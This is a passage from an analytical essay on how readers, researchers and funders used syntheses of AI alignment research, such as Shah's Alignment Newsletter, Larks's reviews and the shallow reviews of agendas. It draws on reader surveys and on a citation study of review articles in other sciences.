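Organisers have repeatedly asked for more criticism. Ray Arnold, who runs much of the review, wrote "Please Critique Things for the Review!" in January 2020. A post three years later asked for reviews of alignment posts to help work out how to do a "proper" alignment review, which suggests that the team did not think it had one. In the review of 2024 posts, Arnold was still asking for reviews, "especially critical ones". One user responded with a review of a post on AI regulation, concluding that it should not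 be chosen. The results that year do not suggest that critical reviews carried much weight. The organiser who announced the results said that not many reviews had influenced his vote, but that at least one by Zack Davis, the reviewer other users disagreed with most, had done so.

A smaller experiment came closer to finding cruxes. In January 2021 a user polled readers on how likely each of 26 claims from the 2019 posts was to be true. A reader can consistently give +9 to two posts that contradict each other, but not a 90 per cent probability to two contradictory claims. The polls drew two comments. More recently the team has experimented with prediction markets, but these are bets on which posts will rank highly, not on whether the posts are right.

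## What readers and researchers did with these works

LessWrong's vote records which posts people valued a year or more later. It is harder to find out whether a synthesis changed anyone's research or funding decisions. Most of the evidence comes from the people who wrote the syntheses, who acknowledged how little they knew.

### Who read the Alignment Newsletter

Shah published audience figures twice, two years apart. The last row of the table is the click-through rate multiplied by the number of subscribers.

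| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | About 4% |
| People following a link | Roughly 90–130 | Roughly 100 |

Shah did almost nothing to publicise the newsletter after its launch. The launch announcement brought in 139 subscribers between the first and second issues. The biggest jump after that came in July 2018, when 112 people subscribed in the week that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about his favourite newsletters.

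In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah estimated that people working on AI safety could account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. He had met eight and heard of two more. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find out who another five were. The rest included students, people at AI startups and people already concerned about AI risk. He found it very hard to tell why people he didn't already know had subscribed.

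This surprised Shah because he wrote for technical safety researchers and left much of their jargon unexplained. He wondered whether the summaries gave outsiders an illusion of understanding, though he thought it more likely that the newsletter was easier to follow than he had assumed. A college student replied that they looked up whatever they did not understand. The student also admitted that Shah might be right in guessing that some people subscribed to feel part of an elite.

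The number of people opening an issue of Shah's newsletter roughly doubled in two years, but the number following a link hardly changed. Shah's explanations included longer summaries, which left less reason to open the paper, and fewer items in each issue. This was partly a success, because he wanted researchers to be able to skip the paper, but it also means that more people probably knew a paper only through his summary. He said he had stopped linking to papers he had no time to summarise because nobody seemed to click on the links.

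### Silence and the risk of a cascade

Apart from one colleague at CHAI, readers gave Shah feedback on the newsletter's content only once every three or four weeks. He was unsure what this meant. He thought somebody on the internet would have told him if he had been wrong, but he might not be achieving anything if he was only saying what people already believed. His best guess was that he told people things they did not know but agreed with as soon as they read them, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way.

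One reader's simpler explanation was that most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on the forum, and those who did might not care about the paper. The reader added that Shah's rule against strong criticism, which seemed sensible for a newsletter, left less that urgently needed correcting. The rule may therefore have kept him from getting some of the feedback he wanted.

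Shah also worried that the newsletter could cause an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read it, so readers could become more confident in a claim when they saw that their colleagues believed it too, although they had all got it from the newsletter.

Shah did not think there was a great danger of readers uncritically adopting his opinions from the newsletter. He thought each issue contained so much that no single idea would stick with everyone, so only big ideas that he repeated often could spread this way. He gave the example of his opposition to the view of AI risk associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a view that was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. A reader thought that separating Shah's opinions from the summaries also protected people. Shah replied that people accept what journalists write uncritically even though they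 know who wrote it. He was worried about researchers judging work outside their own area.

His argument from variety was weaker by 2021. He was covering fewer articles and choosing them partly to fit his own views, so readers were more likely to see the same big ideas repeatedly. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers' beliefs moved towards his.

### Two surveys of readers

In April 2021 Shah asked readers to rate the newsletter and its parts. He got 66 responses, including at least one duplicate, from fewer than 3 per cent of subscribers. Judging by the names people gave, researchers in the field were much more likely to answer than the typical reader. He converted the five possible answers, from "Useless" to "This is amazing!", to a scale of 1 to 5.

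| Part of the newsletter | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries, with a whole issue on one topic | 3.88 |

People who answer a survey about a newsletter usually like it, so the high ratings are not very informative. The ranking of its parts is more useful, though the lower-rated parts scored close together. In 2019 Shah had called the opinions probably the key feature, but readers preferred the regular summaries. The long summaries came last, which surprised him because several people had praised them unprompted. He expected to write fewer of them, and gave infra-Bayesianism as an example of a topic that might now get something shorter.

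In their written answers, people most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum. This fits Shah's main aim of telling researchers about work outside their own area. However, the published results include no reports of anyone changing direction because of an issue of the newsletter.

Daniel Filan, who makes AXRP, a podcast on research into existential risk from AI, ran a broader survey in June and July 2022. He mainly wanted to know how useful his podcast was, and got many other people to promote the survey so that respondents would be less likely to realise it was his. He listed 24 resources, including books, courses, talks, newsletters and Larks's annual review. He asked respondents how useful they had found each one they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). He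 also asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field and to someone paid to do alignment research.

Of the 139 people who described themselves, 99 rated resources. A fault in the survey ruined the results of anyone who went back and changed a rating. Filan reported both the average rating and the total, which is the average multiplied by the number of raters. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly how many people rated the newsletter.

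| Group (they overlap) | Average for the newsletter | Total | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2.5 or lower | 117 | 46 or more |
| People trying to enter the field | 2.7 or lower | 76 | 28 or more |
| People who spend time on alignment problems | 2.6 | 42 | About 16 |
| People paid to do technical alignment research | 3.2 | 19 or lower | 6 or fewer |

Paid researchers rated the newsletter slightly above conversations with other researchers and below only AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams. This is the most favourable result for any synthesis in the survey, but it is based on about six people, and the standard error of 0.4 makes the order near the top uncertain.

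Paid researchers also rated their likelihood of recommending the newsletter to their peers at 3.0, on a scale where 3 meant a 60 to 80 per cent chance. The ML Safety Newsletter got the same score. Both paid researchers and newcomers preferred courses and Robert Miles's videos for newcomers. The newsletter was originally for researchers, and it still seems to have served them best.

Larks's review was not in the leading group on any of Filan's measures. This is weak evidence against the review, because Larks wrote for donors and Filan did not report donors' answers separately. Hubinger's paper on the eleven proposals was not on the list.

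### Donors and funders

Some time after the 2021 edition, Larks wrote on the EA Forum that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that Larks never knew how many people they were helping. They got plenty of karma, but so did posts that took much less effort, and Larks had few other ways to judge the reviews' value. Someone from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, offered to pay for the earlier reviews retrospectively or to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023, but no new ones seem to have followed.

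Another reader asked whether any donors had reported benefiting from the reviews or making specific decisions because of them. Larks said that some had, sometimes years later, but usually without giving a figure. Because the question covered both benefits and decisions, the answer does not show how many of these donors changed their giving. The highlight for Larks was that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the review, though Larks learned of this only much later and did not know of anything Suleyman had done as a result. The clearest case of a review directing money is Larks's own donations.

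Gavin opened the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* by arguing that nobody can improve how the field allocates its resources without knowing the current allocation. He was not mainly trying to direct donations, and he advised readers who wanted to give to use intermediaries such as the Long-Term Future Fund. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes helping funders among its aims, but in 2025 Arb Research did not mention funders in its opening list, although a funder had paid for the work.

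That funder was Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the funder gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 grants and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. It has the equivalent of about 70 full-time staff on this work and receives applications that outsiders never see. Such a funder probably learns little about any single grant from an index compiled from public information at two hours an entry. The index might still help it notice an agenda that nobody had applied to work on.

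No funder seems to have said publicly that any edition changed a grant. This does not show that none did, since funders often do not publish their reasons. The review may also have a conflict of interest, because it lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of the agendas it covers. It does not grade the agendas, which leaves less room for bias than in Larks's comparisons, but the team still decides what counts as an agenda and which critiques to list.

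Researchers check their own entries in the shallow reviews, which makes their use of the reviews easier to see. In comments on the 2023 edition, a Redwood Research employee announced forthcoming work on AI control, and a reader called one entry an excellent description of their own main work. Byrnes noticed that the 2024 edition had left out his agenda on social instincts, and the team added it. The reviews therefore serve as a directory that researchers want to be in. It is harder to tell whether Byrnes's entry led anyone to join him, but in 2025 he was still the only full-time researcher on the agenda.

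### What review articles do in other sciences

Other sciences offer better measurements, because journal articles leave a record of citations. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) asked whether a review article draws attention to the papers it covers or away from them. They used 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals from 1990 to 2016. They counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarise a field, as reviews. About 509,000 of the 5.9 million articles were covered by at least one such review.

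A simple before-and-after count would be misleading, because citations fall with age anyway and reviewers tend to choose papers that are already popular. So they modelled each paper's expected citations in a given year, λ, roughly as

log λ = a + b·t + c·t² + d·log₂(1 + R) + e·P

Here t is the number of years since publication, and R is the number of reviews that have cited the paper so far. P measures how often researchers cite the paper alongside work covered by a review that left the paper out. The model includes P to separate the effect of a review from the effect of being the kind of paper that gets reviewed. The terms in t let citations rise and then fall, peaking in about the fifth year. The model also allows for differences between journals, subjects and individual papers, and λ excludes citations from the reviews themselves.

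When a paper goes from no reviews to one, log₂(1 + R) rises from 0 to 1, so its expected citations are multiplied by eᵈ. The average estimate of d was −0.119, which means about 11 per cent fewer citations in every later year. The formula gives a loss of about 21 per cent after three reviews, though McMahan and McFarland put it at about 30 per cent.

For the papers that reviewers cited, the loss was larger, with a median of 38 per cent for each review. The 11 per cent is the estimate for an average article. McMahan and McFarland think that the articles reviewers never cited, which made up most of the sample, may pull that estimate towards zero. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* reported the 38 per cent median as an average. About 30 per cent of reviewed papers could expect at least a small gain, and roughly one in eight of these could expect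 their citations to more than double.

To see which papers gained, McMahan and McFarland drew networks linking any two papers that a later paper cited together, and compared the seven years before each review with the seven years after. Before a review, the papers usually formed several tight clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosened, and more of the links ran through a few central papers, often the ones that had connected the clusters. For example, after a 1997 review of models that combine climate science with economics and politics, papers on climate modelling had fewer links to each other and more to the new central papers.

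Emerging fields might change in this way without a review. To check, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere, many of which also summarised a field. In this comparison, the estimated loosening of clusters fell from 0.21 to 0.07 standard deviations, so probably much of it would have happened anyway. The remaining effects were small but consistent, and they persisted when the researchers ignored every later paper that cited the review.

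*The kiss of death?*, by contrast, found no significant change in citations to biomedical papers from 1990 after review articles first cited them in 1992 or 1995. McMahan and McFarland think an invited Annual Reviews article has an authority that an ordinary review lacks, which could explain why the two results differ. But the earlier study also had less data and used a different method, so that may not be the reason. In *Literature reviews and innovation*, Clancy concludes that academics and policymakers cite reviews much more than other articles, but that there is little evidence on how much reviews influence them.

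### What carries over to forum posts

The loss of citations to reviewed papers is probably the finding that carries over least to alignment research. McMahan and McFarland suggest that researchers with limited space for references cite the review instead of the papers it covers. A forum post has no such limit, and its writer can link to the original as easily as to a summary. But the Alignment Newsletter's click-through figures suggest a related effect, in which readers rely on the summary and don't open the paper.

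Shah, Larks and Gavin also lacked the authority that comes with a journal's invitation, and Larks wrote under a pseudonym. But when nearly a whole field reads the same newsletter, its editor may have as much influence as an invited expert.

The concentration of attention on a few papers seems more likely to carry over to alignment research, but it should depend on the kind of synthesis. McMahan (2021), in *Does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations*, points out that another author would put different work at the centre of the same review. An index of 800 links barely has a centre, while Hubinger's paper, which presents eleven plans and four questions as a way to think about the whole subject, is much closer to the reviews that McMahan and McFarland studied. So is Shah's review of 2018 and 2019, which presents debate and amplification as depending on one shared hypothesis.

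McMahan and McFarland also argue that a review makes a specialty look like one coherent field by hiding many of its internal conflicts. In most sciences this may be acceptable because it helps outsiders use the work. It does more harm in alignment research, where groups disagree about what the problem is and a newcomer needs to know that before choosing what to work on.

A researcher could test some of this by comparing links to the posts Shah summarised, before and after the issue came out, with links to similar posts he left out. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum show which later posts link to a given post, and Shah's spreadsheet lists the posts he summarised. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that Shah chose posts he thought people should know about, many of which would have attracted attention without him. The five months in 2022 when he published nothing might help, because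 the posts he would have chosen then got no prompt summary. But AI was also progressing rapidly then and people were arguing fiercely on the forums, so a difference in links might have other causes. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison.
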